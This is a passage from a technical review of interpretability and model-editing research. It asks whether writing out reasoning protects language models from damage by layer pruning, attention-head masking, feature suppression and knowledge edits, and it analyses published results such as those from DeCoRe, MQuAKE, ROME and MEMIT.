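MATH-500 shows a similar pattern within a single benchmark. On the half of the problems that needed the shortest reasoning, the pruned model's output was about 20% longer and its accuracy did not drop. On the one-fifth of problems that needed the longest reasoning, its output was 16% longer and its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

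But pruning would produce the same numbers if it only made the model wordier and the pruned model could still solve the easy problems without the extra text. Jing and colleagues favour this reading for GSM8K and call most of the added text redundant, meaning that it exceeds the length of a shorter correct solution. The pruned model might not have been able to find that shorter solution reliably, so their definition does not rule out compensation.

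Their attempts to shorten the reasoning are more informative. They trained the intact and pruned models to prefer short correct solutions:

- On GSM8K, the pruned model's reasoning shrank from 799 to 277 tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The intact model's shrank from 386 to 141 tokens, at a cost of 3.0 points.
- On AIME, the pruned model's reasoning became 18% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 39.6%.

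On GSM8K, the effect of cutting the extra text differed by only 0.8 points between the pruned and intact models. This suggests that the text removed was not essential to making up for the pruned layers, although the shortened pruned model still wrote about twice as much as the shortened intact one. On AIME, much of the extra writing was evidently unproductive. The training may have repaired some of the damage on AIME, because it included the intact model's solutions to problems that the pruned model never solved.

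A direct test would limit both the intact model and the pruned model, without retraining, to the 386 tokens that the intact model used on GSM8K, and check whether the pruned model's accuracy fell further. Measuring protection would also require immediate answers from both models. Jing and colleagues tested one model with one way of answering, and their method of choosing neurons may matter a great deal. Srivastava and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B with two of every four weights set to zero scored 51.9% on GSM8K, compared with 83.5% for the intact model.

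## Switching off attention heads and features used in written reasoning

A language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about a thousand attention heads. Switching off a few dozen of them can harm written solutions more than direct answers, especially if those heads copy information from earlier text. The best evidence comes from a study that reports all four scores needed to measure protection on MuSiQue.

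### Finding and masking retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified retrieval heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. One needle was a tip for visitors to San Francisco, that nothing there beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

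While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if it meets two conditions:

- The token that the model is writing also occurs in the needle.
- The head gives more attention to that token in the needle than to any other token in the text.

A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of the heads in each model scored above 0.1, the threshold they set for a retrieval head.

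Masking a head sets its output to zero. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. The masked models still wrote fluently, but one recommended going to the beach instead of eating a sandwich in the park, as the needle said. If some retrieval heads remained, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park.

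Written reasoning relies more on these heads because, at each step, the model may have to refer back to the question, the supplied paragraphs or its own earlier results.

### Direct answers that barely changed

Wu and colleagues also masked retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on MMLU, MuSiQue and GSM8K. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the three when the model answered directly, but it fell sharply when the model wrote out its steps. The failed solutions omitted important information from the question and used made-up information instead.

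This looks like negative protection, but the direct score on GSM8K may have been too low to fall much. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and found direct scores of only 8% to 35%. If Mistral's direct score was in the same range, masking could not have lowered it by many points.

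MMLU is a better test because models like Mistral usually score far above the 25% expected from guessing. A floor effect is therefore unlikely to explain why the intervention did little to reduce Mistral's direct-answer accuracy.

Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the MLP blocks, which masking leaves intact. That explanation fits closed-book questions, but it shouldn't apply when the model has to find the answer in a supplied text. Testing it requires comparing closed-book and open-book versions of the same questions.

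### MuSiQue in all four conditions

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, ranked the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by retrieval score and masked up to 100 of them, starting with the highest. At each stage, the model answered MuSiQue questions with and without the paragraphs, either directly or with written steps.

When the prompt included the paragraphs, written steps made the losses larger at every stage. The last two columns show the two measures of protection, calculated from the published scores, in percentage points.

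| Retrieval heads masked (open-book) | Direct answer | Written steps | Absolute protection | Relative protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8% | 69.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 51.5% | 59.9% | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| 20 | 49.5% | 57.9% | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| 30 | 47.0% | 50.5% | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| 50 | 46.7% | 47.4% | −10.3 | −11.5 |
| 60 | 46.0% | 41.8% | −15.2 | −18.4 |
| 80 | 44.8% | 32.2% | −23.6 | −30.1 |
| 100 | 38.9% | 23.3% | −26.5 | −32.6 |

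The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,400 questions. With that many questions, absolute protection would have a standard error of about 2 points if the errors in the four scores were independent. The differences at 10 and 20 heads could therefore be due to chance, but those from 30 heads onwards are too large. A floor effect doesn't explain the result, because the direct score had plenty of room to fall, and neither does the choice of measure, because both measures agree.

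When Gema and colleagues masked 20 attention heads, the model scored 57.9% with a chain of thought and 49.5% when answering directly, so the written steps still helped. Chain-of-thought answers first scored below direct answers at 60 masked heads. Gema and colleagues write that this happened with only 20 heads masked, but that is true only if the masked model's chain-of-thought score is compared with the intact model's direct score (58.8%).

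Without the paragraphs, the results are less clear:

| Retrieval heads masked (closed-book) | Direct answer | Written steps | Absolute protection | Relative protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 14.6% | – | – |
| 10 | 7.0% | 14.6% | +0.4 | +5.3 |
| 20 | 6.9% | 15.1% | +1.0 | +9.8 |
| 30 | 6.7% | 12.2% | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| 50 | 6.3% | 13.2% | −0.3 | +5.7 |
| 60 | 6.3% | 10.7% | −2.8 | −12.1 |
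| 80 | 6.4% | 9.0% | −4.6 | −25.0 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 7.3% | −5.5 | −25.9 |

The standard error of absolute protection here is a little over 1 point, so the results for up to 50 heads are compatible with zero protection. Absolute and relative protection also disagree at 50 heads. Only at 80 and 100 heads did the score with written steps clearly fall more than the direct score. The direct score started at 7.4% and so had very little room to fall, but relative protection was also strongly negative at 80 and 100 heads.

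The two tables support part of Wu and colleagues' explanation. Closed-book direct answers changed little, as the group had found with Mistral, but open-book direct answers lost 12 points when 50 heads were masked, so direct answers can also depend on retrieval heads.

Gema and colleagues found an even faster drop on NQ-Swap, a test in which the supplied document contains a false answer and the model is supposed to repeat it. Masking 10 retrieval heads lowered the model's score from 60.6% to 42.9%, whereas masking 10 random heads left it at about 61%. In one example, the masked model gave a different answer from the substituted one in the document.

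### How much of the loss comes from retrieval?

Masking 100 heads removes about a tenth of Llama-3-8B's attention heads, which would probably harm the model whatever those heads did. Gema and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random heads and averaged the results over several draws. The table compares the open-book losses in percentage points.

| | 50 heads masked | 100 heads masked |
|---|---|---|
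| Direct answers, retrieval heads | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| Direct answers, random heads | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Written steps, retrieval heads | 22.5 | 46.5 |
| Written steps, random heads | 5.0 | 25.1 |

Masking 50 retrieval heads gave an absolute protection of −10.3 points, compared with −1.8 points for 50 random heads, so the damage was mostly specific to retrieval heads.

Masking another 50 heads lowered the score for written answers by 24 more points when the heads came from the ranked list and by 20 more when they were random. The additional heads from the ranked list were not real retrieval heads. In this model, the 50th head had a retrieval score of 0.09 and the 100th only 0.05, both below Wu and colleagues' threshold. Much of the later loss therefore reflects general damage, which again affected written answers more. Results for 100 random heads varied widely between draws, with a spread of about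 9 points for written answers.

The comparison with random heads also suggests that masking retrieval heads did not lower written accuracy mainly by stopping the model from rereading its own steps. In the closed-book test, the model could consult only the question and those steps. If rereading had been the main problem, masking retrieval heads should have lowered accuracy more than masking random ones. But written accuracy was about the same after masking 100 retrieval heads (7.3%) as after masking 100 random heads (7.4%), and the two were also close at 50 heads.

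Most of the additional open-book loss therefore probably came from failing to find evidence in the paragraphs. This inference is tentative because the closed-book scores are low. Also, the needle test selects heads that search long texts, and a model may use different heads to reread a short chain of thought.

### Shifting the output of heads instead of removing it

Gema and colleagues' comparison of methods for reducing false answers includes another intervention on attention heads, called inference-time intervention (ITI). It uses small classifiers to find heads whose activations distinguish true answers from false ones, and then shifts their output towards the true ones while the model writes. On MuSiQue, this had very different effects on two sizes of Llama 3:

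| | Open-book, direct | Open-book, written | Closed-book, direct | Closed-book, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, intact | 58.8% | 69.8% | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| 8B with ITI | 45.8% | 38.3% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 70B, intact | 68.6% | 74.4% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| 70B with ITI | 68.1% | 74.3% | 10.9% | 20.4% |

In the 8B model, accuracy again fell more with written steps than without them. Absolute protection was −18.5 points in the open-book test and −7.0 in the closed-book test, and relative protection was negative in both. The intervention did not remove any heads, so written steps can also be vulnerable to interventions other than ablation.

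The 70B model hardly changed in any condition. It may be more robust, or the shift may have been weaker relative to its normal activations. Either way, the 8B model's result doesn't show that such interventions harm written reasoning in larger models.

### Reasoning about images

Models that accept images also have retrieval heads. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured attention instead of looking for copied words, because a model may answer from a chart or photograph that contains no words. They recorded how much attention each head paid to the relevant image or sentence while the model read the question. They then replaced the question with "N/A" and subtracted the attention that remained, since some parts of the input attract attention whatever the question is.

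In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the combined top 5% of heads from four retrieval tasks lowered accuracy on four tests of reasoning about images and mathematics. The average drop was 38.8 points when the model wrote out its steps and 24.3 points when it answered directly. Masking random heads did much less harm.

Absolute protection was therefore −14.5 points. Relative protection depends on the starting scores. Based on the four-test averages, it could be positive only if the intact model was at least 1.6 times as accurate with written steps as when answering directly. That is a large gap for tests with many multiple-choice questions, since guessing raises the direct score.

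Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning in steps requires the model to use the image repeatedly. They add that written answers may also have lost more because the model generated more tokens with its heads masked. An experimenter could separate these explanations by masking the heads for the same number of tokens in both conditions, or by comparing short and long chains of thought on the same problems.

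Some of the damage occurred before the model wrote anything. In earlier retrieval tests, masking the heads only while the model wrote its answer did much less harm than also masking them while it read the prompt. This early damage affects answers both with and without written reasoning.

The written solutions also showed how the masked model failed, which a wrong direct answer would not have done. Given a thermodynamics problem with a diagram, the model replied that there was not enough information, although the diagram was in the prompt.

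### Counting records in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a task that requires one lookup per step. They scattered short records about cities through a long passage and asked the model to count them. In direct mode the model had to give the number immediately, whereas in thinking mode it usually listed the records first.

Listing the records greatly improved accuracy. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers across 12 pairs of models or modes fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the passage lengths and record counts tested.

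The two modes relied on heads that behaved differently. To answer directly, the model used heads that spread their attention over many records at once. To list the records, it used heads that focused on the next one. Shan and colleagues switched off the most important heads for each mode in Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model:

| Effect of switching off heads | Qwen, selected | Qwen, random | Gemma, selected | Gemma, random |
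|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: change in the count, relative to the true number | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Thinking: rise in failures to list the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Thinking: rise in wrong final counts | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The rows for the two modes don't measure protection, because the direct row gives the size of the change in the count and the others give failure rates. Shan and colleagues also switched off 32 Qwen heads at a single token for direct answers, but 128 heads until the end for thinking.

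Switching off the random heads in Gemma shows how errors build up in a written list. It raised failures on the next record by only 6.7 points but wrong final counts by 56.7 points.

Shan and colleagues also tested a brief intervention that could make a model skip a record. Just after the model had listed the fifth city, for example, they replaced its activations at that point with those from after the sixth. In 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, the model skipped the sixth city and continued with the seventh. In 44 of those 45 trials, it then built on the changed text, listing the following city in order and showing no sign of going back for the missing one.

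A completed list can also make a model rely almost entirely on the list, rather than the original passage, for its final answer. Shan and colleagues kept the written list fixed and zeroed the activations for the records in the passage just before the model gave its total. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they zeroed the activations for the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

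### Heads chosen for their role in the chain

Researchers can also choose heads by their effect on written reasoning instead of by what they copy. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, did this for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 32 simple word problems from the SVAMP dataset:

1. They had the model solve a problem with written steps and saved the output of every head at every token of the solution.
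2. They prompted it to answer the same problem directly. Just after the words "The answer is", they replaced one head's output with a saved one and checked whether the model's probabilities for the next token moved closer to those from the written solution.
3. They repeated this for all heads and tokens, and averaged the results for each part of speech, such as verbs or numbers.
4. They took the three most influential heads for each part of speech and combined them into one set.

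They then zeroed the whole set and tested the model three ways: with written steps, with a direct answer, and with only an equation to complete, such as "14 + 312 =". The table gives the number of problems solved out of 32.

| Heads set to zero | Equation only | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen using written solutions | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chosen using random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
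| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Switching off the heads chosen from written solutions reduced accuracy from 65.63% to 0% with written steps and from 31.25% to 12.50% with direct answers. Absolute protection was about −47 points and relative protection −40 points. Switching off random heads left written accuracy at 37.50%, so losing some heads does not by itself explain the drop to 0%.

Switching off the heads also reduced the number of bare equations the model solved from 11 to 3, so they evidently contribute to calculation or to producing numbers as well as to written reasoning. Dura and colleagues conclude that the set supports several overlapping functions.

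The set chosen with random activations is a stricter comparison. Dura and colleagues built it by injecting random numbers in step 2 instead of saved outputs, which tends to select heads whose disturbance has a large effect of any kind. Switching these heads off left 4 problems solved with written steps, compared with 0 in the complete collapse, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 32. The gap was wider, 9 problems solved against 2, when they ranked heads by how far the correct answer regained its lead over the next-best token. The complete collapse may therefore be due as much to the large effect of disturbing the chosen heads as to any special role those heads have in reasoning.

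Switching off randomly chosen heads did not reduce the number of equations the model solved, but it solved 9 fewer problems with written steps. Something other than basic calculation must have failed in those solutions. Accuracy fell by more percentage points with written steps than with direct answers, but the model kept 57% of its original accuracy with written steps and 50% with direct answers. Relative protection was therefore slightly positive, although a difference of one or two problems would reverse it.

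The damaged model sometimes left out the phrase "The answer is", confused the problem with the worked example in its prompt, or garbled numbers, none of which is a mistake in reasoning. Counting how often each condition produces an answer that can be scored would show how much of the loss came from such failures.

### Suppressing features that start written reasoning

An intervention can also target a pattern in the activations that no single head produces. In the study that supplied the direct GSM8K scores above, He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

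Researchers ran 1,000 GSM8K training problems with a direct prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between the prompts when the model began its answer, then tested the effect of increasing each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the chosen feature at the first step raised GSM8K accuracy under the direct prompt from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% under the chain-of-thought prompt.

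Average answer length rose from 17 to 83 tokens, so the feature had probably prompted the model to write out its reasoning. This change at a single step had a lasting effect because the first words of an answer influence whether a solution follows.

He and colleagues also suppressed these features and report that this substantially impaired performance even with a chain-of-thought prompt. The features therefore matter for written reasoning, but they could affect either whether Llama writes out the steps or how well it carries them out. If suppression made Llama return to answers of about 17 tokens, its accuracy could fall by more than 50 points without damaging its ability to carry out the steps. If Llama still wrote more than 200 tokens but made more mistakes, the features would be needed for the reasoning itself. Measuring how much chain-of-thought prompting protects the model would also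 require suppressing the features under the direct prompt.

Output length also needs checking because, if a token limit cuts answers off, an intervention that only makes a model wordier would look as if it had damaged the model's reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the two Qwen models in the study averaged 508 and 510 tokens when they wrote out their steps. The lengths varied so little that a limit of 512 tokens probably cut off most of the answers. Both models scored below 20% with written steps, worse than guessing, but 27% and 33% when answering directly.

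### When losing heads raises a score

Masking attention heads sometimes improves accuracy. Gema and colleagues found that masking 100 random heads raised accuracy from 65.9% to an average of 74.7% on MemoTrap, which tests whether a model can follow an instruction instead of completing a familiar phrase from memory. The same masking lowered accuracy by 25 points on open-book MuSiQue when the model wrote out its steps. A head can evidently support behavior that helps on one task and hurts on another.

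Gema and colleagues also used the masked model to improve the intact one. Their method, DeCoRe, runs both models at every step and favours tokens that the intact model finds much more likely than the masked one. It gives each token a score proportional to

p_intact^(1+α) / p_masked^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that α is 1 and the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, while the masked model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The scores are 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.16 / 0.1 = 1.6, so the second token wins. It depended more on the masked heads, and is therefore more likely to come from the supplied text.

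A version that increases α when the intact model is uncertain raised the 8B model's open-book MuSiQue accuracy from 69.8% to 74.5% with written steps and from 58.8% to 62.0% with direct answers. In the closed-book test, it lowered accuracy with written steps from 14.6% to 13.9%. This agrees with the masking results, in which retrieval heads helped most when the facts were in the prompt and did little when the chain of thought had to draw them from the model's weights.

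## Edited facts and multi-hop questions

A knowledge edit changes which answers are correct, unlike head masking or the curvature edit. It succeeds if the model uses the new fact, including in questions that depend on it. Written steps can help an edit take effect, but that is different from restoring an ability that an intervention has damaged.

### What an edit changes

ROME, one of the best-known editing methods, changes a single matrix W in the MLP block of one layer. This matrix turns a key, computed from the subject of a fact, into a value that helps determine the answer. To insert a new fact, ROME records the key k\* at the last token of the subject and finds a value v\* that makes the model output the new answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* gives the new matrix as

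Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is calculated from the keys in a sample of ordinary text, and including it limits the effect on other facts. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The effect on any other key depends on how closely that key resembles k\*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length, a key with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to k\* receives 80% of the change and a key at right angles to k\* receives none.

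MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once by spreading the change over several neighbouring layers. MEND trains a separate network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. The simplest method is to fine-tune one layer on the new fact while limiting how much its weights can change.

### One question, answered at once or in steps

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, edited Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. They then asked for the capital of his country of citizenship, so the correct answer changed from Washington, D.C. to London.

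The models had to answer immediately. The answer was Moscow after a MEMIT edit, Birmingham after an edit with a related method, AlphaEdit, and "not known" after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Birmingham is not the capital, but it is in the right country, so the new citizenship may have influenced that answer.

If the model wrote out its steps, it would first state that Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom, the fact the edit inserted. It would then only have to recall that country's capital, which the edit did not change. Yao and colleagues discuss this advantage of chain-of-thought prompting but did not test it.

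### The MQuAKE results

Zhong and colleagues did test both ways of answering, on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Vicuna-7B. One set of 3,000 questions uses invented changes. For example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The correct answer to a question about where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters then changes from Emeryville to Beijing. The other set has 1,868 questions, each with one edit based on a real change between April 2021 and April 2023.

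The table shows results when the team inserted only the edits for one question at a time. "Edits recalled" is the share of new facts that the model gave when asked about them individually. Scores are for the old answers in the unedited rows and for the new answers in the other rows. The last two columns give each method's difference from the unedited model in percentage points.

| | Edits recalled | Direct answer | Written steps | Absolute protection | Relative protection |
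|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-J, invented changes** | | | | | |
| Unedited | – | 40.5% | 39.5% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% | +4.7 | +9.9 |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% | +13.5 | +32.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% | +5.8 | +12.6 |
| **Vicuna-7B, invented changes** | | | | | |
| Unedited | – | 30.2% | 36.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 21.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | −6.1 | −0.8 |
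| MEND | 69.2% | 5.2% | 7.0% | −4.1 | +2.2 |
| ROME | 99.7% | 6.9% | 12.1% | −0.7 | +10.7 |
| MEMIT | 95.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% | −4.1 | +2.3 |
| **GPT-J, real changes** | | | | | |
| Unedited | – | 34.3% | 46.8% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | −12.3 | +0.4 |
| MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% | +9.7 | +35.0 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 0.3% | 11.3% | −1.5 | +23.3 |
| MEMIT | 100.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | −8.0 | +9.4 |

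ROME and MEMIT inserted most facts, but the edited models rarely used them in multi-hop questions. After MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for 91.3% of the questions with invented changes, yet it answered only 7.0% of those questions correctly when answering directly. Zhong and colleagues conclude that editing methods hard-code new facts into the weights instead of integrating them with the model's other knowledge.

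Written steps raised the scores for MEND, ROME and MEMIT in all three comparisons, and relative protection is always positive. Absolute protection is clearly positive only for these methods in GPT-J with invented changes and for MEND with real ones. In Vicuna, written steps raised scores by about 6 points before editing and by less afterward. If the errors in the four scores were independent, absolute protection for the invented changes would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the −0.7 for ROME could be due to chance.

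The fine-tuning rows show a floor effect. The models used almost none of the new facts with or without chain-of-thought, so absolute protection mainly reflects which method scored higher before the edit.

With chain-of-thought prompting, ROME worked much better on two-hop questions than on longer ones. After editing, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 37.3% on two-hop questions, from 31.1% to 10.0% on three-hop questions, and from 52.4% to 7.7% on four-hop questions. The longer questions also tend to involve more edits. Accuracy after editing was 23.7% on questions with one edit and 5.0% on those with four.

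Zhong and colleagues don't report direct scores by number of hops, but the overall score limits how high the two-hop score could be. A direct score of 7.4% on 3,000 questions means about 222 correct answers. Even if all of them were on the 1,135 two-hop questions, the direct score on those would be below 20%, about half of the 37.3% with written steps.

### New answers and old answers

A wrong answer after an edit may be either the old answer or some other answer. The old answer would mean that the edit had no effect on that question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, counted both old and new answers for GPT-J on 3,000 MQuAKE questions. They tested PMET, which edits early layers much as MEMIT does, and their own method, IFMET, which adds a second edit in deeper layers.

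| | New answer, direct | New answer, written | Old answer, direct | Old answer, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.7% | 6.8% | 39.6% | 42.8% |
| PMET | 11.2% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 29.4% |
| IFMET | 23.0% | 31.0% | 23.1% | 21.3% |

The unedited model already gave the "new" answer to 7.7% of the questions, presumably because many answers are common countries, cities or languages. Zhong and colleagues measured about the same scores after ROME and MEMIT edits when the model answered directly, so those edits may have added almost no correct multi-hop answers in that setting.

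Editing with PMET had more effect when the model wrote out its reasoning. It raised the share of new answers by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points when the model answered directly.

Whether chain-of-thought appears to protect the model depends on which answer counts as correct. Comparing new answers after the PMET edit with old answers before it, as in the MQuAKE table, gives absolute protection of +2.7 points and relative protection of +11.6. Counting the old answer as correct both times gives −3.8 and −7.1, because written steps made the model abandon the old fact more often. That is desirable when updating a model but not when the model is meant to resist tampering.

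Even a successful edit may leave the old fact in the weights. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* found that after ROME edits in GPT-J, the original answer was among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. Unlearning trains a model to stop giving certain information. If it only suppresses a fact, the model might still reach that fact through different intermediate steps when it answers step by step.

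Edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited fact, and here protection means preserving those abilities. Yao and colleagues found that ROME lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 82.3% to 72.2% on GSM8K and from 71.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. The model kept 88% of its original accuracy on both tests, or 82% on MMLU after correcting for guessing. If the team used the usual formats, with written reasoning on GSM8K and direct answers on MMLU, written arithmetic survived slightly better than direct recall of knowledge. MEMIT hardly changed either score, and neither method did much harm to Llama 3 8B. The team did not test direct answers on GSM8K, so they did not measure whether written reasoning protects arithmetic.

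### Editing many facts at once

The MQuAKE scores fall further when researchers insert the edits for many questions into the same model. With written steps, Zhong and colleagues measured these scores for GPT-J on the invented changes:

| Questions whose edits are in the model | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 11.8% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| MEND | 11.7% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 6.1% |

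On the real changes, MEND lost most of its advantage as the number of edits grew. Its score fell from 38.2% with one edit to 4.6% with all 1,868, while MEMIT's fell from 4.8% to zero.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, report both ways of answering for Llama 3 8B on a filtered version of MQuAKE:

| | One question's edits, direct | One question's edits, written | All edits, direct | All edits, written |
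|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 23.3% | 27.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| ROME | 12.4% | 15.3% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| MEMIT | 13.2% | 18.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

Chain-of-thought answers scored higher than direct answers in every row, but their accuracy still fell as the number of edits grew. They lost slightly more points than direct answers but kept a larger share of their accuracy. With MEMIT, direct answers lost 9.0 points and kept 32% of their accuracy, while chain-of-thought answers lost 11.7 points and kept 35%. With ROME, direct answers lost 10.0 points and kept 19%, while chain-of-thought answers lost 10.7 points and kept 30%. The paper gives no scores for the unedited model, so these figures compare accuracy after a few edits with accuracy after many.

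Liu and colleagues also checked whether every step in the written reasoning matched the correct chain of facts. When the model contained edits for only one question, it gave a correct final answer in 18.0% of cases with MEMIT, but a fully correct chain in only 7.2%. With ROME, the figures were 15.3% and 6.5%. More than half of the correct answers therefore came without the expected chain, so final-answer accuracy may overstate how often the model used the edited facts properly.

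### When the second hop comes too late

Whether a model's direct answer uses an edited fact can depend on where that fact occurs in the question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

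The question about Spain includes the country's name, so the edited early layers can respond to it. In the question about Picasso, the model first has to work out the country. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow this process in GPT-J. At the last token of two-hop questions, information about the intermediate entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and information about the final answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the intermediate entity in layers 17 to 19 made the correct final answer less likely.

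The forward pass has therefore already gone through the edited layers by the time the model identifies Spain. Deeper MLP blocks can still supply Madrid. If the model writes "Spain" first, the next passes start at the first layer with the country's name already in the text, so they can retrieve the edited fact.

Two-hop tests of PMET fit this explanation. Accuracy rose from 50.6% on the old answers to 64.3% on the new ones when the edited fact was the first hop, but fell from 41.7% to 2.9% when it was the second.

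The 2026 study of rank-one editing used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers, one at a time. Its prompts included example questions with immediate answers to discourage written reasoning. "Recall" in the table is accuracy on a rephrased question about the edited fact alone.

| Edited layer | First-hop edit: recall | First-hop edit: two-hop question | Second-hop edit: recall | Second-hop edit: two-hop question |
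|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

First-hop edits worked best in early layers and second-hop edits in late ones. Late layers would have a larger advantage for second-hop edits if the model recalled late edits more reliably. Two-hop accuracy was 5% of the recall rate at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20. Rephrasing a question weakens late edits more, because the subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts are less similar in later layers. Their cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

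Yao and colleagues found the same contrast between two methods in Llama 3 8B. ROME, which they applied to layer 5, scored 16.7% when the edited fact was the first hop and 7.8% when it was the second. WISE, which edits a late layer, scored 49.9% and 67.4%.

Unedited models have the same difficulty. Yao and colleagues could detect the intermediate entity at the last token in 67.8% of the two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, but in only 17.7% of those it consistently got wrong even though it could recall both facts. On average, the entity first appeared around layer 13 when the model answered correctly and around layer 21 when it failed. Copying the missing information to the last token corrected many of these failures.

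A first-hop edit can also fail because the model gives the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, and the question is which country the tallest building is in. The edited model sometimes answers "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". With an edit in layer 5, intermediate answers replaced about 30% of otherwise correct final answers, compared with 3% in the unedited model. This error might do less harm in a written solution, which has to name the tower first anyway, but the study tested only direct answers.

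### Putting the fact where it is needed

If direct answers fail because the edited fact is in the wrong layer, storing it in more layers should help. The rank-one study inserted copies into layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20. Average accuracy on two-hop questions rose to 31.6%, from 16.1% with a single edit in layer 5. However, a score for leaving related facts unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

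IFMET makes its deeper edit with a two-hop prompt, such as one asking for the capital of the country where Barcelona is located. On questions where the edited facts came late in the chain, it raised the accuracy of direct answers to 33.4%, from 6.5% with PMET. Written steps added only 1.8 points more, which would be expected if the deeper edit had already made the fact available within a single pass. They added 11.5 points on questions where the edited facts came early in the chain.

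Written steps raised PMET's own accuracy on the late edits only from 6.5% to 11.9%, and the model still gave the old answer in 43.2% of cases, compared with 47.3% before editing. These results are harder to explain, because writing out the intermediate entity should have given the model another chance to use the edited early layers. The written step may have phrased the fact differently from the edit, or the model may have skipped the intermediate entity. Zhang and colleagues don't analyse the chains, so it is unclear which happened.

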